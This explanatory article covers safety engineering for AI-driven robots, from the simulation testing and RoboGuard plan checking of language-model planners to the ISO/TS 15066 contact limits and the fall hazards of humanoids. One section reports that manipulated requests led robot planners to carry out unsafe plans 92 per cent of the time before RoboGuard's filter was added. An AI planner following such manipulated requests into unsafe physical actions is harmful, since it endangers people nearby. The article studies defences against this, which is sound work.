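Most of these tests use simulators, text or recorded scenes, because researchers can't expose a child to a hazard such as a mug of hot tea. Simulation also lets them repeat tests far more often. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rev Lebaredian of the chip company NVIDIA argues for testing robots for millions of hours in accurate simulations before giving them a physical body. Engineers would need about that many hours to show that a learned safety function reaches level d, but simulated hours count only for hazards that the simulator reproduces.

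A simulation can't show how often a robot will injure people in actual homes, because it simplifies what happens there. A simulated mug may not spill, a simulated gripper may not slip on a wet handle, and steam doesn't fog the camera unless someone programs it to. Simulated people are even less realistic, since real toddlers fall over, grab things and change direction unpredictably. Many simulators also pause while the language model works out its next action, whereas people and objects in a real home keep moving.

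Test results can understate a planner's ability as well as overstate it, depending on what carries out its plans. Utomo reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 60.0 per cent when it directed a VLA on a real robot and 42.9 per cent with a simulated one. It scored 74.0 per cent when it directed a human who operated the robot remotely, perhaps because a person can make sense of a vague instruction.

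A single successful run proves little. Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at the test equipment company Keysight, told Semiconductor Engineering that he often gets different outputs for the same prompt. He wants a strong fallback and rules that software enforces while the robot is running.

### Checking the plan before and during the task

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, one attempt to enforce such rules. RoboGuard sits between the planner and the robot and works in two stages.

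The developer first writes general rules, for example "keep hot drinks out of children's reach". A separate language model applies these rules to the robot's map of the room, which might list a hot mug, a low table and a child. It writes the results in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. In this example, it would write a formula meaning "never put the mug on the low table". This model doesn't receive the owner's request, so a manipulated request can't change the rules.

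A conventional algorithm then checks the plan against the formulas. If a step violates one, the algorithm looks for a plan that satisfies them all and stays as close as possible to what the owner wanted. For example, the robot might still fetch the mug but not put it on the coffee table.

In simulated and real-world experiments with manipulated requests, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, and safe plans worked as well as before. These percentages don't measure how often accidents happen in ordinary use. The algorithm can guarantee that a plan obeys the formulas, but the formulas themselves may be wrong. If the map doesn't record that the tea is hot, or nobody wrote a rule about hot drinks, RoboGuard will approve the plan.

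It also checks the plan rather than the movements. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when conditions change after approval, as when the child crawls in while the robot is already on its way. They built a separate software layer that checks each action beforehand, monitors it while it runs, and can interrupt it, undo steps or hand control to a person. They compared this layer with five alternatives, including a filter modelled on RoboGuard, in 1,000 randomised simulated trials.

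Before execution, the governance-aware methods were about equally good at blocking forbidden actions, and the new layer caught 96.2 per cent of them. During execution, the new layer detected 61.3 per cent of violations, while the filters that only check beforehand detected none. One of these filters, a copy of RoboGuard's design, had no way to monitor the robot once it had started. The new layer reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 to 22.2 per cent. The experiment makes a good case for monitoring, but it involved no physical robot and so doesn't show how well monitoring would work in a real kitchen.

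### Limiting the movement itself

A control barrier function works on the motor commands, so it doesn't need a readable plan and can run underneath a VLA. It slows the robot more and more as the robot approaches a limit, to keep it from crossing.

Let *d* be the distance between the robot and a person, and *d*<sub>min</sub> the smallest distance allowed. The barrier function is

*h* = *d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>

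It is positive while the robot is far enough away, zero at the limit and negative if the robot is too close. The controller must keep *h* from falling faster than a rate proportional to *h* itself:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The engineer chooses the rate constant α. Because *d*<sub>min</sub> is fixed, *h* falls as fast as the gap closes, so the rule limits the approach speed to α × (*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>).

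If α is 1 per second, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and the person is standing still, a robot 1.5 metres away has an *h* of 1.0 metre and may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second. At 0.7 metres, *h* is 0.2 metres and the robot may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres, it may not approach at all. A robot that starts 1.5 metres away and always uses the full permitted speed will be 0.87 metres away after one second, 0.64 after two and 0.55 after three, getting closer to the minimum distance without crossing it.

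The barrier function acts as a filter. If the VLA's command satisfies the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does. For example, if the VLA commands 0.6 metres per second straight towards a person 0.7 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 metres per second. It would let the robot drive sideways at full speed, as long as that didn't bring it closer to the person too fast.

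A larger α lets the robot work faster but requires harder braking. With α at 3 per second, the robot could approach at 3 metres per second when it was 1.5 metres away. To follow the rule from there, it would have to brake at 9 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car in an emergency stop. A home robot on a smooth floor probably couldn't brake that hard, and doing so would certainly spill the tea.

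The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot measures the distance and approach speed correctly, reacts quickly enough and can carry out the command. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres and a person is 0.7 metres away, the filter calculates with 1.0 metre and allows 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.2. It may let the robot come within 0.2 metres of the person. Engineers can add a margin if they know the largest possible error. But a margin doesn't help if the camera software fails to detect a child at all, because the filter then has no distance to put into the formula.

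People also move. If someone 0.7 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 1.4 metres per second to satisfy the rule, and it can't do that if there is a wall behind it. Speed and separation monitoring, an established method for robot arms near workers, likewise depends on measuring people's distance and movement.

Even with perfect sensors, this barrier wouldn't prevent the tea accident. The robot could wait until the child crawled away, put the mug on the coffee table and leave, always staying more than half a metre from her. The child could then come back and reach for the mug. Engineers can add barriers for other quantities, such as the tilt of the mug or the force of the gripper, but only if the robot can measure them. A rule like "Don't leave hot tea where a child can get it" is easier to check in the plan, so a home robot needs both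 kinds of safeguard.

### When AI is part of a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI and functional safety. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by their connection to safety, on four main levels:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety system, such as a neural network that detects people and triggers a stop.
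- **Level B:** engineers use AI to develop the safety system, but it doesn't run in the finished product.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety system but can still affect safety indirectly.
- **Level D:** the AI is outside the safety system, and enough separation keeps it from affecting safety.

The tea robot's planner would be at level C if an independent scanner stopped the robot near people, because bad plans would make the scanner stop the robot more often. If the robot relied on the planner to detect people and stop, the planner would be at level A.

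The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, but engineers can identify ones that would reduce the risk enough. For class III, no such set of methods is known. A large language model or VLA would be hard to place in class I, since nobody can inspect billions of learned numbers the way an engineer reviews a short program. Whether it belongs in class II or III depends on the task and on what its maker can demonstrate.

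One solution in the report is to have a simpler component supervise the AI and keep it within safe limits. Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in which a well-verified controller can override a more capable but less verified one. For the home robot, the VLA could control the arm while a conventional circuit limited its speed and intervened if a scanner detected someone too close. The maker would then have to prove that the scanner and circuit are reliable, which is much easier than proving that the VLA is. This arrangement would probably also spare the maker the outside assessment under the EU's Machinery Regulation. It wouldn't solve the problem of the mug on the coffee table, because the scanner can't determine where a hot drink should go.

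ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, is the successor to the report. It is meant to turn the report's guidance into requirements in one part and provide further guidance and worked examples in the other two. Researchers who tested language-model robots for discrimination and violence want to go further and require independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. Either approach would need an agreed way to test whether a robot recognises a hazard that nobody has mentioned to it.

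## A robot arm that may touch a worker

At some factory workstations, a robot arm and a worker share a bench with no fence between them. In an invented example, the arm takes gearbox housings out of a tray and holds each one while the worker presses in rubber seals. The arm's moving parts weigh 16 kilograms, and the gripper and housing add another 2. The arm follows a fixed program, so it takes the same path for every housing. Sooner or later the worker will reach for a dropped seal at the wrong moment and the arm will hit their hand. The integrator has to make sure the impact doesn't injure them.

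In 2016, ISO published rules for such workstations in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which is less final than a full standard. ISO moved the contact limits into ISO 10218-2 in 2025 without changing them, and ISO/TS 15066 remains the usual reference for them (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

### Four ways to share a workspace

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the four modes of collaborative operation in the specification:

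- In a **safety-rated monitored stop**, the arm stands still whenever the worker is in the shared area. The motors keep their power, so the arm can carry on as soon as the worker leaves.
- In **hand guiding**, the worker holds the arm by a control handle and moves it around.
- In **speed and separation monitoring**, the arm may move while the worker is nearby, but it has to stay far enough away to stop before they touch.
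- In **power and force limiting**, the moving arm may touch the worker, but the force and pressure must stay below set limits.

An integrator can combine these modes. At the gearbox bench, the arm could use speed and separation monitoring while the worker fetches a new tray, then switch to power and force limiting while the worker and the arm work on a housing together.

### Stopping before contact

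Speed and separation monitoring repeats the gate calculation from the fenced cell many times a second, because both the arm and the worker may be moving. The protective distance is the smallest gap that still lets the arm stop before the worker can reach it. If both move at constant speed until the arm brakes, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 comes to

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *B* + *C* + *Z*

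Here *v*<sub>h</sub> is the worker's speed towards the arm, and *v*<sub>r</sub> is the arm's speed towards the worker. *T*<sub>r</sub> is the time the system needs to detect the worker and start braking, and *T*<sub>s</sub> is the time the arm then needs to stop. *B* is the arm's braking distance. *C* is how far the worker can reach past the point where the sensor detects them, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring both positions.

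Suppose the worker walks at the usual 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second. A laser scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs but not their outstretched arms, so *C*, the allowance for reach, is 1.1 metres.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
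| Arm moves before it starts braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Arm brakes | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Worker reaches past the detected position | 1.10 m | 1.10 m |
| Measurement errors | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| **Protective distance** | **2.32 m** | **1.80 m** |

Most of the distance comes from the worker, so halving the arm's speed saves only about half a metre. A worker at the bench stands less than a metre from the arm, so this mode would keep the arm still all day. A camera that located the worker's hands could remove most of the 1.1 metres, but the worker's safety would then depend on the camera, which would have to be about as reliable as the gate switch in the fenced cell. For close work, the integrator therefore has to accept that the arm may touch the worker and limit how hard it can do so.

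### Two masses and a spring

ISO/TS 15066 uses a simple collision model to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The model treats the arm and the body part as two masses and the soft tissue between them as a spring.

The robot arm's mass in this model is its effective mass, the mass that takes part in the impact at the point of contact. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, which for the gearbox arm is 2 + 16/2 = 10 kilograms. The specification also gives an effective mass for each body part, such as 2 kilograms for the forearm. Zanella and colleagues point out that this is more than the forearm's own mass of about 1.4 kilograms because part of the upper arm moves with it.

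Let the arm have effective mass *m*<sub>R</sub> and speed *v*, and let it hit a body part of effective mass *m*<sub>H</sub> that is standing still. The spring slows the arm and speeds up the body part until both move at the same speed *u*. At that moment the spring is as short as it will get, and the force on the tissue is at its highest. Momentum doesn't change during the collision, so

*m*<sub>R</sub>*v* = (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)*u*

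The arm started with an energy of ½*m*<sub>R</sub>*v*², and the two masses together now have ½(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)*u*². The difference has gone into the spring. Replacing *u* with its value from the first equation gives

*E* = ½*mv*², where *m* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

Physicists call *m* the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* holds an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives the limit:

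*v* = *F* / √(*km*)

For a hand, ISO/TS 15066 gives an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 newtons per metre) and a force limit of 140 newtons for lasting contact. The limit is 280 newtons for contact of up to half a second. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the reduced mass of the arm and hand is 10 × 0.6 / 10.6 = 0.57 kilograms, and the arm may hit the hand at up to 280 / √(75,000 × 0.57), or about 1.4 metres per second.

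The chest has the same force limits but an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. The reduced mass is therefore 8 kilograms, which gives a speed limit of 280 / √(25,000 × 8), or about 0.6 metres per second.

The arm is allowed to hit the hand more than twice as fast as the chest because the hand is lighter and moves away when hit. When the hand's tissue is most compressed, the hand is already moving at 1.3 metres per second, and the tissue has absorbed only 0.5 of the arm's 9.2 joules. The chest hardly moves, so its tissue absorbs 1.6 of the arm's 2.0 joules. Stiffness has the opposite effect, because the bony hand is stiffer than the chest and this lowers its speed limit. If the hand were as heavy as the chest, its limit would be only 0.36 metres per second.

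The table shows the results of the same calculation for other body parts. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce the force, stiffness and mass values from ISO/TS 15066, and the speeds are for the 10-kilogram arm. The last column is for a body part that is clamped and can't move.

| Body part | Force limit, lasting contact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, brief contact, free to move | Speed limit, lasting contact, clamped |
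|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

The limit for contact with the face doesn't double when the contact is brief. The lower leg counts as a whole body of 75 kilograms because a standing person can't pull a leg out of the way.

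### Where the limits come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pressure at which pain begins by pressing a small metal block against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the force until it hurt. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), only the pressure limits for clamping come from the Mainz study, while the force limits, including the 140 newtons for hand and chest, are preliminary estimates from older literature.

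Behrens and colleagues also report that the pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people would already feel slight pain at the limit. Readers can easily mistake this to mean that the limits protect three quarters of people from any pain.

Because the Mainz study tested only slow pressure, the doubling for brief contact is based on other experiments. Behrens and colleagues tested both kinds of contact on 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. They tested clamping with a hand-cranked device like the one in Mainz. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before the blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves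 beneath it. No one was injured, even slightly.

With a blunt, padded surface, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. Doubling the clamping limit for impacts is therefore about right on average, but it allows too much force on some parts of the body. With a small metal block, the average ratio for pressure was 2.8.

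Behrens and colleagues propose limits that differ most from ISO's on the trunk. For an impact on the breastbone or chest muscle they propose 110 newtons, where ISO allows 280. That would lower the gearbox arm's speed limit for the chest from 0.63 to 0.25 metres per second. For the back of the hand they propose 250 newtons, which would lower the speed limit only from about 1.4 to 1.2 metres per second. Their tests may not match a free collision exactly, since straps held the volunteers in place. Even so, the chest limit that ISO kept in 2025 deserved review, because it came from estimates in the literature and is more than twice the measured value.

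The Mainz pressures have also been hard to reproduce. Behrens and colleagues tested eleven people with the same metal block and found far lower thresholds on average. For the abdomen, they calculated 49 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 335 from Mainz. They doubt the Mainz figure because that pressure over even one square centimetre would take about 335 newtons, but the Mainz researchers reported a force of only 36. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body, and their results were much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues.

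Later experiments suggest that no single pain threshold applies to every contact. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports impact tests on 37 volunteers, using two contact surfaces and two places on the body. Its results differed considerably from those of earlier studies, which its authors attribute to the different contact conditions. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square metal blocks of three sizes against the arms of eleven men. Near the elbow, the men felt pain at 20 newtons with a 7-millimetre block, 64 with a 14-millimetre block and only 32 with a 24-millimetre block.

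Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating the permitted force as pressure times contact area. By that rule, an arm with twice the contact area could move twice as fast. The rule also predicts that the largest block would be the easiest to tolerate, but the elbow results don't show this. Eleven men are too few to overturn the rule, but an integrator would be unwise to use it to justify a higher speed without measuring the force.

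### Criticisms of the model

Unlike a simple spring, human tissue stiffens as it is squeezed and absorbs energy like a shock absorber, though Behrens and colleagues think the spring model still estimates the peak force well. The model's estimates differ more from measurements on robots. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a measuring device. In some cases an arm could move four times as fast as the ISO formula allows and still stay within the force limits, partly because soft padding absorbed energy and the arms reacted to the collision. The device imitated a hand with a spring and a piece of rubber, so the tests checked how the robots behaved, not whether a hand behaves like a spring.

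Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) argue in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* that the ISO limit is too strict because it assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the arm and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues answer convincingly that the force peaks when the spring is at its shortest, before any bounce, so a bounce can't change the peak.

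The estimate of the arm's mass is a better target for improvement. An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. A nearly straight arm hits harder along its own length because its joints can't give way. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a small Franka arm in many postures and compared the resulting speed limits with those from ISO's constant estimate. ISO's limits were on average 10 to 44 per cent lower, depending on the body part. But in some postures the real mass can exceed the estimate, so the arm may hit harder than the limit allows.

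ISO/TS 15066 is also unclear about clamping. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification first defines the two kinds of contact by whether the body part can move away, and later by both that and how long the contact lasts. Suppose the arm comes down on the worker's hand as it lies on the steel bench, detects the contact and backs off within 0.2 seconds. The contact is brief but the hand can't move, so it fits neither kind properly. An integrator who treats it as an ordinary brief contact would use the free hand's speed limit of 1.4 metres per second. One who keeps the 280-newton limit but treats the hand as immovable would use 0.32 metres per second.

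If the arm doesn't back off, the limit for lasting contact applies. Zanella and colleagues note that even then the ISO approach uses the mass of a free hand, which would allow the gearbox arm to move at 0.68 metres per second. Treating the hand as immovable lowers this to 0.16 metres per second. They conclude that the ISO approach may underestimate the risk in clamping, especially for the neck, hands and arms. This is probably the most serious fault in the rules, because a worker's hands are the body part most likely to be between an arm and a bench.

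The model does not cover sharp objects. Under ISO/TS 15066, integrators should avoid sharp contact, but many workpieces, such as sheet metal and circuit boards, have sharp edges. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung a wedge, a pointed corner and a thin metal sheet at pig feet 720 times, using pendulums in place of the robot and the human arm. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, between 20 and 63 per cent of the impacts cut the skin, depending on the shape and on the mass behind the foot. Nineteen impacts damaged tendon or bone. Below 0.5 metres per second, only the pointed corner cut the skin, and only when the foot had the heavier mass behind it.

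Pig skin differs from human skin, so the exact percentages may not apply to people. But the gearbox arm's limit of 1.4 metres per second for a free hand is well within the range of speeds at which edges cut. In earlier tests by the same group, where the pig claws couldn't move away, cuts occurred easily at 0.25 metres per second and above.

People also differ in how much force they can tolerate. Behrens and colleagues found that men tolerated more than women in much of the trunk, arms and legs, and they calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. Older people tend to feel pain sooner, according to Lucas and colleagues. None of these studies tested children, so the limits are a poor guide for a robot in a home.

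Finally, the model covers collisions, not work in which the arm and the worker stay in contact for hours. Zanella and colleagues mention an arm and a worker carrying a load together, which could strain the worker's muscles and joints even if the force stayed well below the limits.

### Why the limits are set at pain

ISO chose the onset of pain as its boundary, and injury starts well above it. According to Behrens and colleagues, studies on volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling takes about three times as much force as the first pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), which tested 40 men at 29 places on the body, suggests a similar margin. Pain began at averages of 24 to 107 newtons, and the most the men could bear averaged 90 to 430 newtons.

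This margin addresses several of the criticisms. If a worker is more sensitive than average, or the arm's effective mass is somewhat higher than estimated, the likely result is a more painful knock, not a broken bone. Researchers can also ethically test pain on living people. Data on injuries come largely from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which are a poor guide to where mild injuries start.

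However, the margin covers blunt contact and doesn't help much with sharp edges. It may also be too small for clamping. In the model, force rises in proportion to speed, so an arm that hits an immovable hand at 0.68 metres per second instead of 0.16 exerts more than four times the force limit for lasting contact.

### What the limits cost in speed

Limits set at the onset of pain make robots slow, so Behrens and colleagues ask whether these limits are too cautious for blunt contact with a free body part. An arm carrying a housing 60 centimetres takes about one second at the chest limit of 0.63 metres per second. It takes more than four seconds if the worker might lean forward and be hit in the face, and eight if the arm could also clamp their face against something. A worker could probably fetch the housing faster by hand.

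Zanella and colleagues calculated how the Franka arm's speed limit depends on the information available to its control system. If the system can determine that only a free forearm is in the way, and it calculates the robot's effective mass exactly, the robot may move at about 1.7 metres per second on average. If the system can't determine which body part is in the way or whether something could clamp it, the limit is 0.10 metres per second. They note that most industrial installations use fixed worst-case limits like this one, partly because sensing systems aren't reliable enough and partly because smaller companies prefer a simple setup.

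Padding can recover some of the speed. Svarny and colleagues found that a soft robot skin reduced the force of brief impacts by about 40 per cent. For a hand clamped by a larger arm, the UR10e, they calculated that the skin would raise the speed limit from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. An arm with spare joints can also move into a posture that lowers its effective mass. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and in simulation their arms could move faster within the ISO limit. An arm that combines modes can move quickly while the worker is away and slow to the contact limit when they return.

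### Why the application is collaborative and not the robot

Manufacturers sell light arms with rounded edges and force sensors as "collaborative robots", or cobots. Zanella and colleagues warn that buyers may assume such an arm is safe on its own and leave out other protection. This is why the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 uses "collaborative" to describe only applications, not robots.

The gearbox arm is allowed to hit a free hand at up to 1.4 metres per second. If someone moves the tray so that the hand could get caught between it and the gripper, the limit falls to 0.16 metres per second, even though the robot itself is unchanged. The integrator therefore has to test the finished workstation, usually by driving the arm into a measuring device at the points where it could hit someone. Svarny and colleagues also recommend measuring these forces on site, because padding, stop settings and the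 direction of impact all changed the forces they recorded.

### When nobody knows the path in advance

With a fixed program, the integrator can check the arm's path for places where it passes close to the worker's face or could trap a hand. If the company replaces the program with a learned policy so that the arm can take housings from a jumbled bin instead of a neat tray, the arm may take a different path for every housing. The integrator no longer knows which points to measure, which body part the arm might hit, or whether there will be something behind that body part. Without further safeguards, they would have to assume that the arm could clamp the worker's face anywhere along its path, and limit its speed to 0.08 metres per second.

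One solution is to restrict where the policy may move the arm. While the worker is at the bench, a conventional safety controller can stop the arm from rising above the worker's chest or coming within a hand's width of the bench. The policy still chooses the path within those limits, but the arm is much less likely to hit the worker's face or trap a hand. If the worker can't lean into the permitted area and nothing else there could trap them, the integrator can justify using the contact limits for hands, arms and chests that aren't trapped, which let the arm move at about 0.6 metres per second.

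The controller can also recalculate the speed limit while the arm is moving. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's changing posture, and the controller can work out the effective mass from that. Identifying the nearest body part is harder because it takes a camera and usually another neural network. If that network misclassifies a face as a forearm, the gearbox arm could hit the face at about nine times the speed limit for a face.

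An energy tank limits the policy in a different way. It is a number in the control software that tracks how much more energy the arm may use to speed up. Every command that speeds up the arm lowers the number, and when it reaches zero, the software scales the command down. Benzi and colleagues designed a controller with an energy tank and tested it in simulation. It can change the arm's energy limit depending on which body part is closest, and it doesn't need an exact model of the arm. The limit is strict because the controller treats every body part as immovable. With the 0.5 joules that ISO allows for a brief blow to the hand, the gearbox arm could move at only 0.32 metres per second, even if the hand were free to move.

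Energy tanks suit learned policies because they work regardless of how the policy chooses its movements. Zanella and colleagues cite work in which a policy learned by trial and error to do its task within a set energy budget. The control barrier functions described for the home robot can enforce the same kind of limit. But Zanella and colleagues consider most existing energy-based methods too specific to one task to combine easily with AI controllers.

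None of these limits controls what the arm picks up. An arm running a policy trained on varied objects might grasp a screwdriver left in the bin and carry it point first towards the worker at a speed that is safe only for a blunt gripper. Keeping loose tools out of the bin is a simple precaution, but people have to remember it.

A learned policy may also react badly after contact. If it learned in training to push harder when a housing sticks in the bin, it might also push harder when a hand is in the way. A separate safety function that can override the policy should therefore control how the arm reacts to a collision.

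Retraining is another reason to set limits for the whole permitted space, because a retrained policy may move the arm along paths that nobody has measured. If the integrator has tested the worst points in that space at full permitted speed, the results still hold after retraining, as long as the arm, its tool and the objects it handles stay the same.

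## Humanoid robots that fall when power is cut

A humanoid robot on two legs stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls when the power is cut. Engineers call such a robot dynamically stable. A robot arm on a bench is statically stable, because when it loses power its brakes lock and the bench carries its weight. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that dynamically stable robots pose a hazard that statically stable ones don't. The usual emergency stop cuts the power, so using it on a humanoid can cause an accident.

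### How a robot keeps its balance

A robot standing still stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. That area may measure only 25 centimetres from heel to toe, with the centre of mass almost a metre above it. According to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng*, inertial sensors measure the body's tilt, other sensors measure the joint angles, and the software shifts the body, swings the arms or takes a step to bring the centre of mass back.

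Suppose a humanoid 1.8 metres tall loses power while leaning forward by 2 degrees. If its joints stay stiff, it tips over like a pole. While the lean is small, it grows as

θ(*t*) = θ<sub>0</sub> cosh(*t*/τ), where τ = √(2*L*/3*g*)

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the initial lean, *L* is the robot's height and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, which makes τ about 0.35 seconds. The robot leans by 4 degrees after half a second and 17 degrees after one second, and it hits the floor after about one and a half seconds. A person in front of it could easily miss the lean during the first second, which leaves about half a second to get out of the way.

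Restoring power helps only if done quickly. With 15 centimetres of foot in front of the ankle, the robot can push itself upright with its toes if power returns within about half a second. After that, it has to take a step or it will fall.

### The energy of a fall

If this robot weighs 80 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases

*E* = *mgh* = 80 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 550 joules

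That is five times the energy of the delivery robot at full speed. The top of the robot reaches about 6 metres per second. A smaller humanoid is less dangerous, but a 35-kilogram one still releases about 170 joules if its centre of mass drops half a metre.

The collaborative limits for robot arms allow a person's chest to absorb roughly 1.6 joules in a brief contact. This can't be compared directly with the 550 joules the fall releases, because the limit covers only energy that goes into the person's tissue, while much of the fall's energy goes into the floor and the robot's own joints. How much reaches a person depends on where they stand and which part of the robot hits them.

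However, the force would stay within the limit for brief contact only if the chest absorbed less than 0.3 per cent of the energy. If it absorbed a tenth, the spring model from the previous section would give a force of about 1,700 newtons, six times the limit. The model is unreliable at such forces, but 1,700 newtons is well above the level at which bruising starts, so a serious injury is plausible. The robot may also pin the person to the floor, and people may make things worse by trying to catch it.

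A falling robot can also hurt people by dropping what it is carrying, and its lithium battery may catch fire if the impact damages it (Robot Today, *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*). In August 2026, a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw off a shower of sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*).

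### What the robot can do instead

Keeping the power on isn't always safer. Kiến Thức points out that a robot that keeps its motors running to recover its balance can go on moving with a lot of energy if the software has made a mistake. Designers have several alternatives, which differ mainly in what must still work after a fault.

In a controlled crouch, the robot bends its knees, lowers itself to the floor and only then cuts the power. This takes perhaps two seconds, during which the leg motors, tilt sensors, computer and power supply all have to work. The power supply is the easiest of these to back up. At an assumed 1 kilowatt, the crouch uses about half a watt-hour, which a small battery could supply. But the battery doesn't help if a knee has seized or the balance software has crashed.

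**Self-collapse.** The German company Neura Robotics makes 4NE1, a two-legged robot weighing about 80 kilograms. Its founder, David Reger, says in a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. To do this, the robot has to detect the fault early, and its joints have to give way in the right order. Collapsing requires less working equipment than crouching, because electric motors can slow the descent without outside power if a switch shorts their windings. The robot should land near its own feet, but its centre of mass still drops about as far as in a topple, so someone kneeling beside it would be in danger. Reger is describing his own product, so independent fall tests would be better evidence.

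A **recovery step** can work after a push or a slip, when nothing in the robot has broken. It takes working legs, sensors and software, and enough power for a fast movement. It also needs clear floor to step on, and in a crowd somebody may be standing there.

Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal, "It will not fall." Such a robot stays upright even if all its systems stop, at least on level ground, but it can still tip over. If its centre of mass is 50 centimetres high and 30 centimetres behind the front wheels, it starts to tip when it brakes harder than 5.9 metres per second squared. A load held out in front might move the centre of mass 15 centimetres forward and 20 centimetres up, which would lower that limit to 2.1. Qin's claim therefore holds only if load and braking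 are limited. The robot also can't climb stairs.

**An exclusion zone.** Agility, an American company, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory. The cage protects people even if everything on the robot fails, though its gate needs a reliable switch. Without walls, the exclusion zone has to be large. While a 1.8-metre robot falls, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres, so the robot would have to lose power while the person was at least 4.2 metres away. Outstretched arms and measurement errors would add to this distance.

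A fixed arm's emergency stop can be a simple circuit because the response is always the same. A humanoid's safety system may have to select a crouch, a step or a collapse, so it needs data on the robot's posture, any failures and the positions of people nearby. Amit Goel of NVIDIA, which announced a safety system for humanoids in 2026, told the Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must communicate often. Frequent communication is reasonable for a robot that can't just switch off, but it makes the safety system more dependent on the complex software it supervises.

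### Accidents in 2026

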